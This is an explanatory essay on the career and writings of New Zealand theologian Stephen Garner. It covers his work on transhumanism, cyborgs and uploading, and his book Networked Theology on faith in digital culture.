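# Stephen Garner, New Zealand theologian of technology

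## His career from computer science to theology

Stephen Garner is a New Zealand theologian who writes about technology, digital media and popular culture. He trained as a computer scientist and worked in the information technology industry before turning to theology. He lectured at the University of Auckland, then moved to Laidlaw College, an evangelical college in the same city, where he headed the School of Theology and later became Academic Dean. He is now a Senior Research Fellow there. With the media scholar Heidi Campbell he wrote *Networked Theology* (2016), a book on religious faith in digital culture.

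Theologians have something to add to debates about technology because many of those debates depend on questions that engineering does not settle. Whether people should try to live for centuries, or to merge with machines, depends partly on what a human being is and what a good life requires. Religious thinkers have long debated both questions, and many of the people who will have to decide are religious. Garner makes a similar point in a talk summary in *Speakers and Presentations*, the conference programme of ISCAST, an Australian network for science and Christian faith. He writes that new technologies raise "existential questions about our humanity" as well as everyday ones about work, security and education. He also knows computing better than most theologians do, so he is less likely to object to technology that nobody is developing.

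### Computing, then theology

Garner earned a BSc from the University of Canterbury in 1989 and an MSc with honours there in 1992, according to Eva Burrows College's *Stephen Garner*, a profile from the Salvation Army college in Australia where he now teaches part-time. His MSc was in computer science, and he then did several kinds of work in information technology, according to his publisher's profile, Baker Academic's *Stephen Garner*. Neither profile names an employer or gives dates for this work. He completed his next degree ten years after the MSc, so he probably worked in the industry mostly in the 1990s, but it is not known for how many years.

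Garner's next degree was a Bachelor of Divinity, in 2002, from an institution that his profile lists only as "BCNZ". The initials stand for the Bible College of New Zealand, as Australian University of Theology's *Laidlaw College* confirms. The minister Joseph Kemp and the businessman Robert Laidlaw founded the college in 1922 as the Bible Training Institute. It became the Bible College of New Zealand in 1972 and Laidlaw College in August 2008, according to Laidlaw College's *Our Heritage*. Te Ara's *Bible Training Institute*, in the government's online encyclopedia, and NZQA, the state authority that accredits the college, give the same lineage. Garner's later post at Laidlaw was therefore a return to the college where he had taken his first theology degree, though perhaps not to the same campus, since the college already taught in Christchurch as well as Auckland.

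Garner seems to have combined his training in computer science and theology early. According to his biography in the ISCAST programme, from about 2024, he had spent 25 years helping people to live "faithfully and ethically" with digital technology. He would therefore have started around 2000, before he finished his divinity degree.

He then went to the University of Auckland for a doctorate, which he completed in 2007. The university was reorganising its theology teaching at the time, and in November 2002 it announced a School of Theology headed by its own professor (University of Auckland, *School Of Theology Formed*, 2002). Four church colleges (Baptist, Catholic, Anglican and Methodist) had taught theology degrees in partnership with the university since 1990, and their staff continued to teach in the new school. Garner therefore did his doctoral work at a secular university among several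 denominations, after a first theology degree at a single evangelical college.

His thesis was about transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as disease, ageing and death. Transhumanism is a claim that people ought to lengthen their lifespans, not a forecast that lifespans will lengthen. The short definition in *Thinking Christianly about smart phones*, a page on the British Christian blog Psephizo, also contains the word "should" and refers to transcending the limits of the physical body.

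Christian replies to transhumanism usually begin from the *imago Dei* (Latin for "image of God"), the teaching, drawn from the first chapter of Genesis, that God made human beings in his own image. Christians have never fully agreed on what this image is. Some have identified it with reason, others with the capacity for relationship or with a task that God gives. The statement of faith in Laidlaw College's *Annual Report 2019* puts the teaching alongside two purposes, fellowship with God and the stewardship of God's creation. If the image is a fixed feature of the human body or mind, altering that feature looks dangerous, but if it is a task, using tools to change the world may be part of carrying it out. In another talk summary in the ISCAST programme, the independent researcher Sandra Godde asks whether people are "living souls" made in God's image or merely "hackable animals".

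### The Auckland lectureship

By March 2009 Garner was a lecturer in practical theology at Auckland, according to a list of members in the Interchurch Bioethics Council's press release *John Key called on to retain Bioethics Council*, which spells his first name "Steven". An undated profile from the Faraday Institute, a centre for science and religion in Cambridge, gives the same post and spelling. The year he started is uncertain, and he may have begun soon after his doctorate or even before he finished it.

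Practical theology starts from what believers and communities do and asks how they should live. *The Vagaries of Theology* (Habets, 2025) gives the more common account, in which systematic theology works out the doctrines and practical theology then applies them. (Myk Habets later became Head of Theology at Laidlaw himself.) The order matters for a subject such as technology because a congregation that starts to stream its services has already made a decision about what worship is, often without noticing. A practical theologian begins with that decision. Garner aims to offer "practical and life-giving wisdom for individual and community life", according to his Eva Burrows College profile.

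In 2011 he earned a postgraduate certificate in academic practice, a qualification in university teaching. That year he also spent a few weeks as a visiting scholar at a theological college in Adelaide. His host, the theologian Steve Taylor, described the visit in the blog post *some serious theology* (Taylor, 2011). Garner lectured in a new introductory course on media and culture and helped to plan another on the Bible and popular culture. He also gave the college's annual theology lecture, on how a modern university with students of many faiths should teach sacred texts, a question closely related to his own job.

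Garner's parting gift to Taylor was connected with *bro'Town*, a prime-time cartoon about a group of boys growing up in Auckland. Both men had written about the series, Garner in an article for *Studies in World Christianity* relating it to contextual theology. Contextual theology draws on the culture and place in which it is done. Its theologians treat a local comedy's jokes about God, and the audience's laughter, as evidence of what faith means in that place, rather than just as illustrations of a doctrine worked out elsewhere. Taylor notes that one of the *bro'Town* annuals opens with a letter from God.

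### Return to Laidlaw

Garner moved to Laidlaw sometime between September 2011, when Taylor still described him as a theologian from the University of Auckland, and 2015. In 2013 he contributed to a piece on legalising euthanasia in *Ingenio*, the university's alumni magazine. This suggests he may still have been on the staff, but he was also a graduate, so it is weak evidence.

By 2015 he was Head of School for theology. His account of that year in Laidlaw College's *Annual Report 2015* is largely about administration. The college had just restructured its staff, and the school had to absorb distance learning and the graduate school, teach by video between campuses and, for the first time, run one coordinated timetable. The qualifications authority also inspected the college, with special attention to two theology programmes, the Diploma in Christian Studies and the Master of Theology. It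 gave the college its highest rating, "Highly Confident", up from "Not Yet Confident" five years earlier. Garner also reports that the school introduced the position of senior research fellow, a title he now holds.

The National Principal, Rod Thompson, left in December 2015, and the college had no successor ready. Throughout 2016 Garner and Nigel Smith, who had headed the School of Social Practice, ran the college as co-chairs of its Senior Leadership Team. Roshan Allpress took over as principal on 1 February 2017.

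Garner became Academic Dean at some point between 2016 and 2019. Martin Sutherland held that post in 2015, and the college's history gives Garner's title in 2016 as Head of School. Garner was still Head of Theology when he led *Living wisely with technology*, a PYM workshop for Presbyterian youth workers. The workshop's undated notice mentions his book with Campbell as already out. The college's 2019 annual report lists him as Academic Dean and records that Habets arrived as Head of Theology in July of that year. It is unclear whether Garner held both posts for a time. The deanship covered more than theology, since the college also trained counsellors and schoolteachers. In 2019 the college had 955 students and taught 95 courses.

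Biographies of Garner differ on his current job because some are out of date. Baker Academic and Lausanne Movement's *Stephen Garner*, a profile from an international evangelical network, both list him as academic dean and senior lecturer at Laidlaw College. But on 17 April 2024 the college announced the theologian Maja Whitaker as its new dean, in Laidlaw College's *Appointment of Rev. Dr Maja Whitaker as Academic Dean* (2024). The announcement does not mention Garner, so he may have stepped down that month or earlier.

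The newer profiles agree. The ISCAST programme lists him as a Senior Research Fellow at Laidlaw and a consultant at thirdSpaces Consulting. The biography accompanying his recorded talk *AI and Spiritual Life* adds work for several Australian theological colleges. One is Eva Burrows College, which hires him for particular courses as a sessional lecturer. The older Lausanne profile also lists him as a senior research fellow, but at the Australian College of Theology in Sydney. He held that separate appointment alongside the deanship, so it is not evidence that he had already taken up his present role at Laidlaw.

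### Church councils and scholarly networks

Alongside these jobs, Garner has sat on several church and scholarly boards. The Interchurch Bioethics Council has the most direct link to public policy. New Zealand's Presbyterian, Anglican and Methodist churches set it up in 2000, originally as a commission on genetic engineering, according to the Presbyterian Church of Aotearoa New Zealand's *ICBC*. The council studies biotechnology from spiritual, ethical and cultural perspectives, prepares study guides for churches and community groups, and makes submissions to government. Its subjects have included stem cells, euthanasia, Covid vaccines and gene editing. Garner was a member in March 2009, but the dates he joined and left are not known. Most of the ten members at that time came from medicine or biology, and he was the only one whose listed doctorate was in theology.

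The press release from that month gives an idea of how the council works. The government planned to abolish Toi te Taiao, the state's Bioethics Council, and the churches' council wrote to the prime minister, John Key, to object, without quoting scripture or appealing to doctrine. Its main argument was that the remaining official committee dealt only with human reproduction, so no public body would be responsible for euthanasia, nanotechnology or the transplanting of animal organs into people. It also argued that science moves fast enough to need constant watching by a body independent of any lobby group.

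This is a fair example of public theology, which addresses questions facing a whole society in terms that non-believers can weigh. The letter was a joint one, so it shows the council's approach and only indirectly Garner's. If anyone can accept the argument without the faith, it is hard to see what the theology contributed. One answer is that faith supplies the motive and the values, and leads people to look at problems that others neglect. The University of Otago describes its Centre for Theology and Public Issues in similar terms, as drawing on Christian "resources, insights and compassionate values" for the common good. The term "public theology" was still strange enough in 2010 for Bradstock, a new Otago professor, to joke about it in the title of an inaugural lecture, *Public Theology? No thanks, I'll stick with the normal kind*.

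Garner is a lay member of his denomination. He has served on a leadership subcommittee of the Presbyterian Church and on the board of Bishopdale Theological College in Nelson, whose students have taken Laidlaw qualifications. The Lausanne Movement, which grew out of a 1974 congress on evangelism in Switzerland, lists him as a member of its Theology Working Group, which works on doctrinal questions. His membership places him within mainstream evangelical Christianity.

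Garner gave papers at the annual meeting of the Global Network for Digital Theology, a scholarly body, in 2023, 2024 and 2025, two of them on artificial intelligence. The meeting is held online and at Spurgeon's College in London. In the ISCAST programme, Garner describes digital theology as covering the use of digital tools in theological study, the effect of digital technology on worship and Christian formation, and ethical reflection on digital culture. He has also served on the network's board. His ISCAST biography lists him as a current member, but the biography beside his recorded talk uses "has served", so he may since have left.

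Garner also co-chairs the human enhancement and transhumanism unit at the American Academy of Religion, the main North American association of scholars of religion. The unit chooses papers and arranges sessions on the subject for the association's annual meeting. In June 2024 he and three colleagues, Melanie Dzugan, Jacob Boss and Seth Villegas, held an open online forum about research and resources in the field. He first published in the field in 2005, two years before he finished his doctorate, with an article on transhumanism and Christian social concern.

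## The thesis and the writing on transhumanism and cyborgs

Martin Sutherland and Nicola Hoggard-Creegan supervised Garner's doctoral thesis, which he submitted in January 2007. In *Transhumanism and the imago Dei*, Garner (2007) asks why human beings are technological and how they should use their technological power. The answer to the second question depends partly on the first. Christians have reason to hold people back if they build machines out of pride, but have to help decide what is worth making if God made people to be makers.

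Garner's thesis is subtitled "narratives of apprehension and hope". Narratives of apprehension are the stories people tell about technologies whose potential they both admire and dread. Garner's examples are artificial intelligence and virtual reality. Transhumanists add to the unease by declaring that humanity is about to take control of its own evolution and create a better, posthuman future.

### The created co-creator and the cyborg

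Garner's answer to both questions rests on the created co-creator, an image that the Lutheran theologian Philip Hefner developed in *The Human Factor* (1993). In a later lecture, *The Created Co-Creator Meets Cyborg* (Metanexus), Hefner explains that people are created, in that God made them through evolution and they did not choose the bodies they were born with. They are also co-creators, because evolution produced an animal that makes culture and uses it to change the world and itself. For Hefner, technology is therefore a natural human activity, and its purpose is to bring about the future most wholesome for the nature that produced us. Garner's abstract ends with a similar call for "wholesome and hopeful technological agency".

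This image may be too vague to guide anyone. Hefner reports that some critics call it blasphemous and a danger to the environment, while some admirers treat it as permission for genetic engineering and cloning. He thinks the critics overlook how much people already create, and the admirers forget that they are creatures who must answer for what they do. That is a fair reply, but it does not help a co-creator decide which experiments to refuse. Victoria Lorrimar, in *Human Technological Enhancement and Theological Anthropology*, discusses the image's "ambiguity as a metaphor" and asks why Hefner's work has an "imaginative deficit". Her index has no entry for Garner, so her criticism is of Hefner's idea and not of Garner's use of it. It still matters for Garner's second question, since anyone who wants to know how to use technology needs more than an image.

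Hefner takes more seriously the objection from critics from poorer countries that only people in rich, highly technological societies can really be co-creators. These critics also argue that the image flatters such people and leaves out everyone else. Some of them would keep the image but treat being a co-creator as a basic human right, so that people who lack food or schooling could claim the chance to create.

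The created co-creator is a hybrid of creature and creator, which theology usually keeps apart, so Garner connects it with the cyborg. According to Hefner's lecture, the medical instrument designer Manfred Clynes and the psychiatrist Nathan Kline coined the word "cyborg" in 1960 for an enhanced man who could survive in space. The cultural critic Donna Haraway later used the cyborg as an image of how people already live, mixed up with animals and machines.

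Garner argues that hybrids disturb people because they blur the categories people use to organise the world. If a patient thinks with the help of a brain implant made by a company, for example, it is hard to say whether the implant is the company's product or part of the patient, and the law treats products and people very differently.

Visions of the cyborg also offer hope. They contain an eschatology, a teaching about the final future, which may compete with the Christian one. Garner responds by looking for hopeful stories in the Christian traditions of social concern, the subject of the 2005 article, and hybridity, the subject of a chapter he published in 2011. He writes that these stories "supplement" the apprehensive ones, which suggests that he thinks some of the fear is justified.

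### Common ground with transhumanists

Garner (2005) wrote *Transhumanism and Christian Social Concern* partly for transhumanists. The article appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, whose publisher listed the office of James Hughes, one of the transhumanists Garner discusses, as its postal address. It begins with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that a transhumanist can still "embrace most traditional values". Garner asks whose values Bostrom means, then tests the claim against those of the Christian social justice tradition, mainly in its Protestant form.

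Garner finds a good deal of agreement between Christianity and transhumanism. Both hold that the world is not as it should be and that people can improve it. The prophets Micah and Amos demand justice and condemn economic oppression, and in Luke's gospel Jesus announces good news for the poor and sight for the blind. Transhumanists also want to restore sight, help disabled people walk and free people from poverty, and Garner notices echoes of the biblical language in some of their writing. He admits that churches have often failed to live up to this tradition, and says he is comparing transhumanism with the Christian ideal.

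The comparison is also selective in its treatment of transhumanists. Garner distinguishes democratic transhumanists, who want wide and equal access to new technologies, from libertarian ones, who put individual choice first and resist regulation. He deals mostly with the libertarians because they had written much of the literature. Some of his objections are therefore weaker against Hughes, a democratic transhumanist.

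Garner draws on Ian Barbour, a physicist and theologian, to explain why people with similar aims disagree about technology. Barbour describes three views of technology: as a liberator, an oppressor, or an ambiguous instrument of power. Transhumanists take the first view, while Christians can hold any of the three. The French writer Jacques Ellul was a pessimist, while Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, is an optimist. Barbour held the third view, which fits the Christian belief that people are capable of both great good and great evil. Garner comes close to this view when he calls technology "a two-edged sword".

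### Uploading and cloning

Garner's sharpest disagreement with transhumanists is over uploading, the hypothetical transfer of a person's mind to a computer. Christians have usually understood a person as an embodied being, part of a physical world that God values, but uploading treats the body as a temporary container for the mind. Garner adds a social objection from the science writer Margaret Wertheim, who asks why anyone would fight for justice on earth if they expected to live like a god in cyberspace. He also cites Brenda Brasher, a scholar of religion, who fears that people with enhancements will look down on those without them.

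Transhumanists reply, Garner reports, that an uploaded person could have every experience a biological person has and could stay in touch with the physical world. He answers that solidarity often grows out of shared experience. If an uploaded mind ran many times faster than a human brain, its experience would soon have little in common with anyone else's. He also asks who would pay for the computers and what the uploaded would owe the people maintaining them.

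The question about maintenance is the stronger of the two because it does not depend on any theology and would arise even if uploading worked perfectly. The argument from shared experience is weaker, since people often care about others whose lives are very unlike their own, including animals. Garner concedes that uploading was not feasible, and says his main concern is the intention to reject the body. That concern does not apply to someone who loves bodily life and would upload only to avoid dying. Garner also raises the same concern about Christians who care so much about saving souls that they neglect physical need and the environment.

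He is much more favourable to biotechnology, where he follows the Lutheran theologian Ted Peters. Peters rejects the idea that human DNA is sacred. He argues that what nature has given us is not automatically better than what we could make of it, and that people who can use technology to do good have a duty to do so. But Peters distrusts the commercial and political forces that shape technology, so he is wary of cloning. He worries that parents and companies would come to treat a cloned child as a product that has to meet quality standards.

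Peters thinks this would offend against the child's dignity, which he bases on the love of other people and ultimately of God, not on having unique genes. (Identical twins have the same genes, and nobody thinks they have less dignity.) Garner contrasts this with Hughes, who bases personhood mainly on mental abilities. Hughes's approach makes it possible to rank people by their cognitive development and give them different rights, whereas for Peters a newborn baby has the same dignity as an adult. This is an important advantage of Peters's view. Its weakness is that it gives a non-believer no reason to think that a child whom nobody loves has dignity, since that child's dignity depends entirely on God's love.

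### A test from Paul's letters

Garner also proposes a practical test for Christians, adapted from Paul's first letter to the Corinthians. The Corinthians disagreed about whether they could eat meat sacrificed to idols. Paul told them that they were free, but that not everything they were free to do was beneficial. Garner draws three steps from this. First, believers may do as they like provided that it does not compromise their loyalty to Christ. Second, they must not do anything that would destroy another person's faith. Third, if an action meets both conditions, they should defend their freedom to do it.

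His example is psychiatric drugs. A Christian, or a Christian community, would first ask whether using a drug honours God, or at least does not conflict with their understanding of God's will. They would then ask how it affects other people, including those well beyond their family and friends. If both answers are satisfactory, they can consider going ahead.

Garner does not work through individual cases, but two examples show how the steps might apply. Suppose a mother is too depressed to look after her children and her doctor recommends an antidepressant. Few Christians believe God wants her to stay ill, and her children would benefit, so taking it passes both steps and nobody in her church should pressure her to refuse. Now suppose a healthy student wants a stimulant to do better in exams. The first step might depend on whether he is using his abilities well or cheating. The second is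 harder, because if the drug works, other students may feel they have to take it too.

The test sets the order of the questions, with the chooser's own wishes last. It permits a drug by default, so a Christian who wants to forbid one has to show that it fails one of the first two steps. This rules out both a blanket ban on new drugs and the libertarian view that the choice concerns only the person taking them.

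Garner's test does not settle what God's will is. He accepts that Christians will argue about this and says they should. In the second step, he asks about every effect on others, whereas Paul forbade only one kind of harm, the destruction of someone's faith. Almost every technology harms somebody a little, so almost none would pass if any harm ruled a technology out. If benefits can outweigh harms, Christians need a way to compare them, and Garner does not provide one in what he calls a brief sketch. The first step also means nothing to people who do not believe in God, so the test can guide Christians but could not serve as public policy.

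### Risk and the poor

Garner addresses the poor most directly in the article when he discusses risk. Bostrom divided technological risks into existential ones, which would wipe out or permanently restrict intelligent life that originated on Earth, and endurable ones, which individuals or communities would survive. Garner chooses to discuss the endurable risks, but he does not argue that the existential ones are unlikely or unimportant.

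His reason is that the Bible shows particular concern for people without power, and people with few resources are the least able to cope with a disaster that others survive. A single figure for a technology's risk therefore does not show the large differences between the people exposed to it. Garner cites the theologian Elaine Graham, who argues that social and economic inequality may threaten human dignity as much as biotechnology does.

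His first case is food aid. African countries facing famine had to decide whether to accept grain that included genetically modified varieties. Rich countries with doubts about such grain could buy something else, but these countries had to weigh the risk against hunger. Garner wants policies that give recipients more control, though he does not conclude that donors should stop sending the grain. He mentions a Nuffield Council on Bioethics report, which suggests that donors could mill the grain first. Milled grain cannot grow, so the modified crop would not spread into local fields.

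Garner's second case is generic medicines, for which he cites a newspaper report on AIDS drugs in Africa. The drugs already existed, but many of the people who needed them could not get them. He accepts that companies need to recover their research costs, but points out that the usual reassurance that prices will eventually fall does little for people who are suffering now. This is a good argument against assuming that inventing a treatment is most of the work. It is less useful for working out how to pay for the next treatment, and Garner leaves the conflict between access and research funding unresolved.

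To manage these risks, Bostrom recommended developing beneficial technologies before harmful ones. Garner is sceptical, asking who would decide which are which, given that libertarian transhumanists resist state direction and that economic and political interests influence even apparently rational decisions.

### Differences that may be insurmountable

Despite this common ground, Garner thinks that Christians and transhumanists have "potentially insurmountable differences" over what a human being is, how people are saved and what the final future will be. Christians believe human worth comes from God, while many transhumanists base it on abilities such as reason and autonomy. Secular transhumanists expect people to save themselves through their intelligence, whereas Christians expect salvation from God. Christians also believe that the human condition will reach fulfilment only in the coming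 kingdom of God, however much technology improves it in the meantime.

Some transhumanists don't think the two are so far apart. Besides Bostrom's remark about traditional values, Garner cites Hughes and the philosopher Mark Walker as arguing that transhumanism has room for religious values. Walker goes furthest, proposing a theology in which people use technology to become more like God. Bostrom and Garner could both be right, because Bostrom is talking mainly about values and conduct and Garner about beliefs. A Christian can take a drug that slows ageing, and support fair access to it, without believing that it brings salvation.

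Garner concludes that Christians can work with transhumanists on particular projects and should help to develop new technologies as well as use them. He says that rejecting technology automatically would betray the command to love one's neighbour.

### "The Hopeful Cyborg" and its critics

Garner published a second article in 2005, "Hacking with the Divine", in the journal *Colloquium*. In *The Spirit in the Network*, the philosopher Coeckelbergh (2010) lists it among attempts to find spiritual meaning in technological practices. Coeckelbergh describes it in a single clause, as a proposal to use hacking as a metaphor for how theology engages with technology, which is too brief to show what Garner thought theologians could learn from hackers.

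More is known about "The Hopeful Cyborg", his chapter in *Transhumanism and Transcendence* (2011), a collection edited by the theologian Ronald Cole-Turner. The fullest account is in a review of the book, Bardziński (2015), in *Between Bioconservatism and transhumanism*. Garner defines a cyborg as an organism, usually human, "that has had technological artifacts added to its physical being". This includes people with pacemakers and artificial hips as well as people with brain implants, so many people are already cyborgs by his definition.

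Garner then asks whether Christian theology has a place for such hybrids. He draws on Hefner and the theologian Anne Kull, who argue that a created co-creator can go beyond its biological limits, and who compare the cyborg with Christ. He also points to the Christian idea that believers are citizens of heaven while they live on earth. Bardziński describes the Christ of this comparison as "demi-human and demi-god", but mainstream Christianity teaches that Christ is fully human and fully divine, so the phrase may be the reviewer's own. Garner concludes that hope comes from thinking through the tension between wonder and anxiety, and that churches, universities and the wider public all need places to do this.

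These examples show that Christians are used to the idea of one being with two natures or two loyalties, but not that it is good to combine a person with a machine. A Christian could accept everything the creeds say about Christ and still refuse a brain implant. The argument works better as a reply to people who find hybrids inherently disturbing, and Garner set out to address that unease in his thesis.

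Garner welcomes the cyborg but rejects uploading, and the two positions are consistent because a cyborg keeps its body while an uploaded mind discards it. In the collection's next chapter, the feminist theologian Jeanine Thweatt-Bates makes a related distinction, arguing that transhumanists tend to separate mind from body, while feminists who follow Haraway insist that people are material beings.

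Haraway's cyborg is still hard to reconcile with the *imago Dei*. She says the cyborg was not created in Eden, and she uses it to attack the idea that human beings stand apart from other creatures. Midson (2015) starts from this difficulty in his thesis, *The Cyborg and the Human*, and asks whether theologians can use the cyborg at all. He thinks they can, but only if they stop placing human beings at the centre and rethink both Eden and the image of God. Garner acknowledges in his 2005 article that Christians give humanity a privileged place in one form or another, so accepting Haraway's cyborg in full would require him to give up more than Hefner's image does.

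The conservative criticism is mostly of the 2011 book as a whole. Alex Carr, a doctoral student at Dallas Theological Seminary, praises the contributors' understanding of transhumanism but says they read the Bible inconsistently. His main example is Karen Lebacqz's claim that "Redemption trumps Creation and Fall". He also objects that they all accept evolution. Carr does not name Garner, and only some of this applies to him. Hefner's idea of the co-creator does depend on evolution, but Garner starts from the creation story in Genesis, and he agrees with Carr that technology cannot save anyone.

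Kyle Hubbard's review of *Transhumanism and Transcendence* in *Christian Scholar's Review* does not name Garner either, though it mentions the two chapters on cyborgs. Hubbard complains that Lebacqz jumps from Jesus's miracles to approval of enhancement without an ethical argument about particular technologies. Garner's 2005 article does better, since it discusses particular technologies and offers a test, though an incomplete one. Hubbard also finds wide agreement among the contributors that transhumanists undervalue the body and expect people to achieve what only God can. Garner had made both criticisms six years earlier.

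Miller (2022) takes a harder line, and argues that the image of God "shuts the door on transhumanism". An article in Mind Matters (2022), which cites Cole-Turner, adds that people must be human to have human rights, and that Christian transhumanists have no stable definition of a human person. Both pieces are aimed at Christian supporters of transhumanism, and Garner is at most a sympathetic critic of it. (The Christian Transhumanist Association's *Transhumanism and Transcendence* page lists him as a contributor to the 2011 book, which does not make him a member.)

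His view of dignity partly answers the point about rights. If people have worth because God values them, they do not lose it when they get an implant. But he does not say how to tell whether a being altered beyond recognition, or an uploaded copy of someone's mind, would still be a person with that worth. Miller can at least give a definite answer by rejecting such changes altogether.

Garner's 2015 chapter, listed in his Eva Burrows College profile as "Christian Theology and Transhumanism", has a subtitle that pairs the created co-creator with bioethical principles. He had already connected the two in 2005, when he used Peters to argue that people must do good as well as avoid harm, and suggested that the *imago Dei* could help reconcile that duty with respect for individual choice. His 2023 chapter, "Angels and Robots", is about the religious side of transhumanist popular culture. By then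 he had spent years studying religion in comics, games and online communities.

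## Networked Theology and the study of digital culture

Garner published an article on religion in cyberspace in 2004, a year before his articles on transhumanism, so his work on the two subjects overlapped. From about 2010 he wrote more and more about the media that people already use, according to his publication list at Eva Burrows College. Practical theologians start from what believers do, and far more believers had phones than brain implants. Decisions about everyday media are also more pressing, since a parent whose twelve-year-old wants to join a social network has to answer soon, while a Christian can put off deciding what to think about mind uploading.

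Some of this work is about comics, film and television. "Morningside for Life!", his 2011 article, discusses *bro'Town* and contextual theology. He has since written about Batman and apophatic spirituality, the tradition that God is beyond anything people can say about him, and reviewed the science fiction series *Altered Carbon* and *Westworld*. Stories like these are worth studying because many people who never read theology get ideas about heaven and sin from them. The risk is that a theologian can interpret almost any superhero as a saviour. Learning what Auckland viewers made of *bro'Town*'s jokes about God would also require asking them.

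### The argument of the book

Heidi Campbell, Garner's co-author on *Networked Theology*, is a professor of communication at Texas A&M University who studies how religious groups use the internet. In *How to Live Your Faith in a Digital Age*, a review of the book for the American evangelical network The Gospel Coalition, the reviewer could not recall a paper at a recent conference on media and religion that did not cite her. The book draws heavily on her earlier research. Garner added theology and, in the reviewer's view, an international outlook that kept the book away from the usual American stories.

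Campbell and Garner's *Networked Theology* starts with the theology of technology and then explains new media theory for readers unfamiliar with it. According to Annalee Ward's (2017) review, they define technology broadly, to include how people produce a device, the values of their culture and the setting in which they use it. On this definition, a church that starts to stream its services adopts the platform's comment box, viewer count and video suggestions along with a camera. People who could not read were disadvantaged as societies came to depend on writing, and Ward sees a parallel with people who have no internet access today.

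The second chapter introduces the network, the image on which the rest of the book depends. Campbell and Garner write that people's relationships with information and with each other have changed from "static, controlled structures to dynamic, adaptive connections". Authors and audiences have also become harder to tell apart. A student who watches a sermon can caption and post a thirty-second clip of it, and far more people may see the clip than heard the sermon.

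In the third chapter they describe religion under these conditions, which they call networked religion. It has five characteristics:

- **Networked communities:** people build loose, changing sets of religious contacts as well as, or instead of, belonging to one congregation.
- **Storied identities:** they put together an account of who they are from their own experience, and present it to others.
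- **Shifting authority:** religious leaders have to compete for influence with people who hold no office.
- **Convergent practices:** believers combine prayers, teaching and rituals from several sources.
- **Multisite reality:** their religious lives online and offline run into each other.

Shifting authority is the easiest to see. The Gospel Coalition's reviewer mentions Tim Challies and Rachel Held Evans, who were unknown until they found readers online. The reviewer also mentions Albert Mohler, who was already influential through magazines and radio and used the internet to reach more people. Campbell and Garner say that the internet can help established authorities as well as challenge them.

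The fourth chapter discusses ethics through a lawyer's question to Jesus in Luke's gospel, "Who is my neighbour?" Jesus replies with the story of a Samaritan who helps an injured stranger. Campbell and Garner argue that digital culture makes neighbours harder to identify because geography no longer decides whom a person deals with. They count people whom a Christian meets only through a screen as neighbours.

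In the fifth chapter they ask how a faith community can work out its own response to new media. They recommend a "discernment process" that draws on the community's beliefs, so that churches neither ignore digital culture nor accept it uncritically. Doing this as a community also makes practical sense. A family that keeps its daughter off a social network may cut her off from her friends, but she loses much less if all the families in her youth group agree to wait a year.

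In the last chapter, on appropriate engagement, Campbell and Garner offer a simple guide, which is to love God and love your neighbour. They expand on it with a verse from the prophet Micah, who tells people to act justly, love mercy and walk humbly with God.

A church might use the guide when moving its announcements to social media to reach its youth group. Justice would require it to ask who would no longer see them, and Campbell and Garner give the example of older people who are uncomfortable with social media. Out of mercy, someone might phone those members, or a teenager might offer to teach them to use it. Humility would mean not expecting social media to solve the church's problems, as Campbell and Garner warn against relying on technology for quick fixes.

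The older members are an example from the book, but the rest of the case is hypothetical, and neither reviewer reports a congregation that has tried the method. It looks useful for finding people whom enthusiastic planners would overlook, but less useful when two good aims compete for the same money. If the church can afford either a printed newsletter or two more hours of a youth worker's time, Micah gives no basis for choosing between them. Garner's 2005 test for new technologies didn't settle such choices either.

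### What the reviewers thought

*Networked Theology* won the 2018 Clifford G. Christians Ethics Research Award, and reviewers mostly liked it. Ward thinks its best feature is that it makes the values of digital life visible, so that readers can question them. The Gospel Coalition's reviewer praises it as a model for thinking about technological change without being reactionary. As an example, he uses the network image to explain why younger people are less willing to defer to traditional authorities. They are used to getting information from many connections at once, which he finds a better explanation than a church leader could give by denouncing them as "postmoderns".

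The reviewer, who mistakenly calls Garner an Australian, has mild reservations. He finds much of the book academic in tone and says readers should not expect instructions for particular situations. Ward adds that specialists will already know much of the material, but that is reasonable in a book meant to introduce pastors to media theory and media students to theology.

Ward's more interesting doubt is about the method. Campbell and Garner call for systematic, step-by-step analysis of a culture that is fast, fluid and always remixing itself, and she suspects that people who have only ever lived with digital media may find this "quaint". She may be right, but this is a weak objection to using the method, since people who grew up with credit cards still benefit from adding up their spending once a month. Speed is the more serious problem, because a church that takes a year to reach a view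 on one platform may find that its teenagers have moved to another.

The network may also be a limited image of the church. In a 2024 article in the journal *Cursor_* on how digital theologians describe the church, Frederike van Oorschot proposes to sharpen the image and work out both its limits and its potential. One possible limit is that people can leave most networks by no longer logging in, while the parts of a body, to which Paul compared the church, cannot choose to leave it.

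### Presence through a screen

Ward's other doubt concerns the neighbour. Christians believe that God became a human being with a body, and she wonders how people will receive that message when bodily presence is no longer central to how they practise their faith. In *Rethinking relationships in cyberspace*, Midson and O'Donnell (2020) quote Douglas Groothuis's stronger claim that electronic communication "lacks the personal presence at the heart of biblical discipleship".

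The New Testament gives some support to both sides. Paul cared for distant churches by letter, and his letters were useful enough that Christians kept reading them, but he also told several of those churches that he longed to see them. The parable of the Samaritan also supports both sides, since a Samaritan who could only send messages could have called for help but could not have bandaged the man's wounds. Online contact can therefore be real care, but a church that offered nothing else would fail some of its members badly.

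Another difficulty is that software now chooses much of what people see. The Samaritan came across the injured man by accident, and the two belonged to hostile peoples. Michael Raubach, who reviewed *Networked Theology* favourably, argues elsewhere that a virtual community is only "a single self – enclosed in the mirrored walls of curated algorithms". Midson and O'Donnell think he may be overstating this but agree that curation may reduce people's exposure to those unlike themselves. This is a harder problem for Campbell and Garner than the lack of bodily presence online, because if a Christian's neighbours are the people she encounters, a company that arranges those encounters to keep her scrolling has some control over whom she will love.

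Garner returned to the subject of presence in "Eschatological Companions" (2020), an article on Christian hope in virtual worlds. In the abstract, he describes these worlds as existing "in continuity with our physical environment" and asks how they shape people's thinking about bodies, gender and relationships. His references include studies of virtual reality as a treatment for fear of spiders and for children's pain. He also cites an article on Gamergate, a campaign of harassment against women in video gaming, and Julian Dibbell's "A Rape in Cyberspace", a report of a sexual assault by one player's character on others in a text-based online world. Both sets of references support the idea of continuity because they show that experiences in virtual worlds can help or harm people in ordinary life.

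Midson and O'Donnell report that Garner thinks people can rethink what it means to be embodied in digital settings, and that the solidarity technology makes possible might foreshadow the future Christians hope for. In 2005, he feared that uploading would destroy solidarity. The two views are compatible, because someone who puts on a headset keeps their body, as Garner's cyborg does. But solidarity is an unreliable sign of the kingdom of God, because the Gamergate harassers also showed solidarity with each other.

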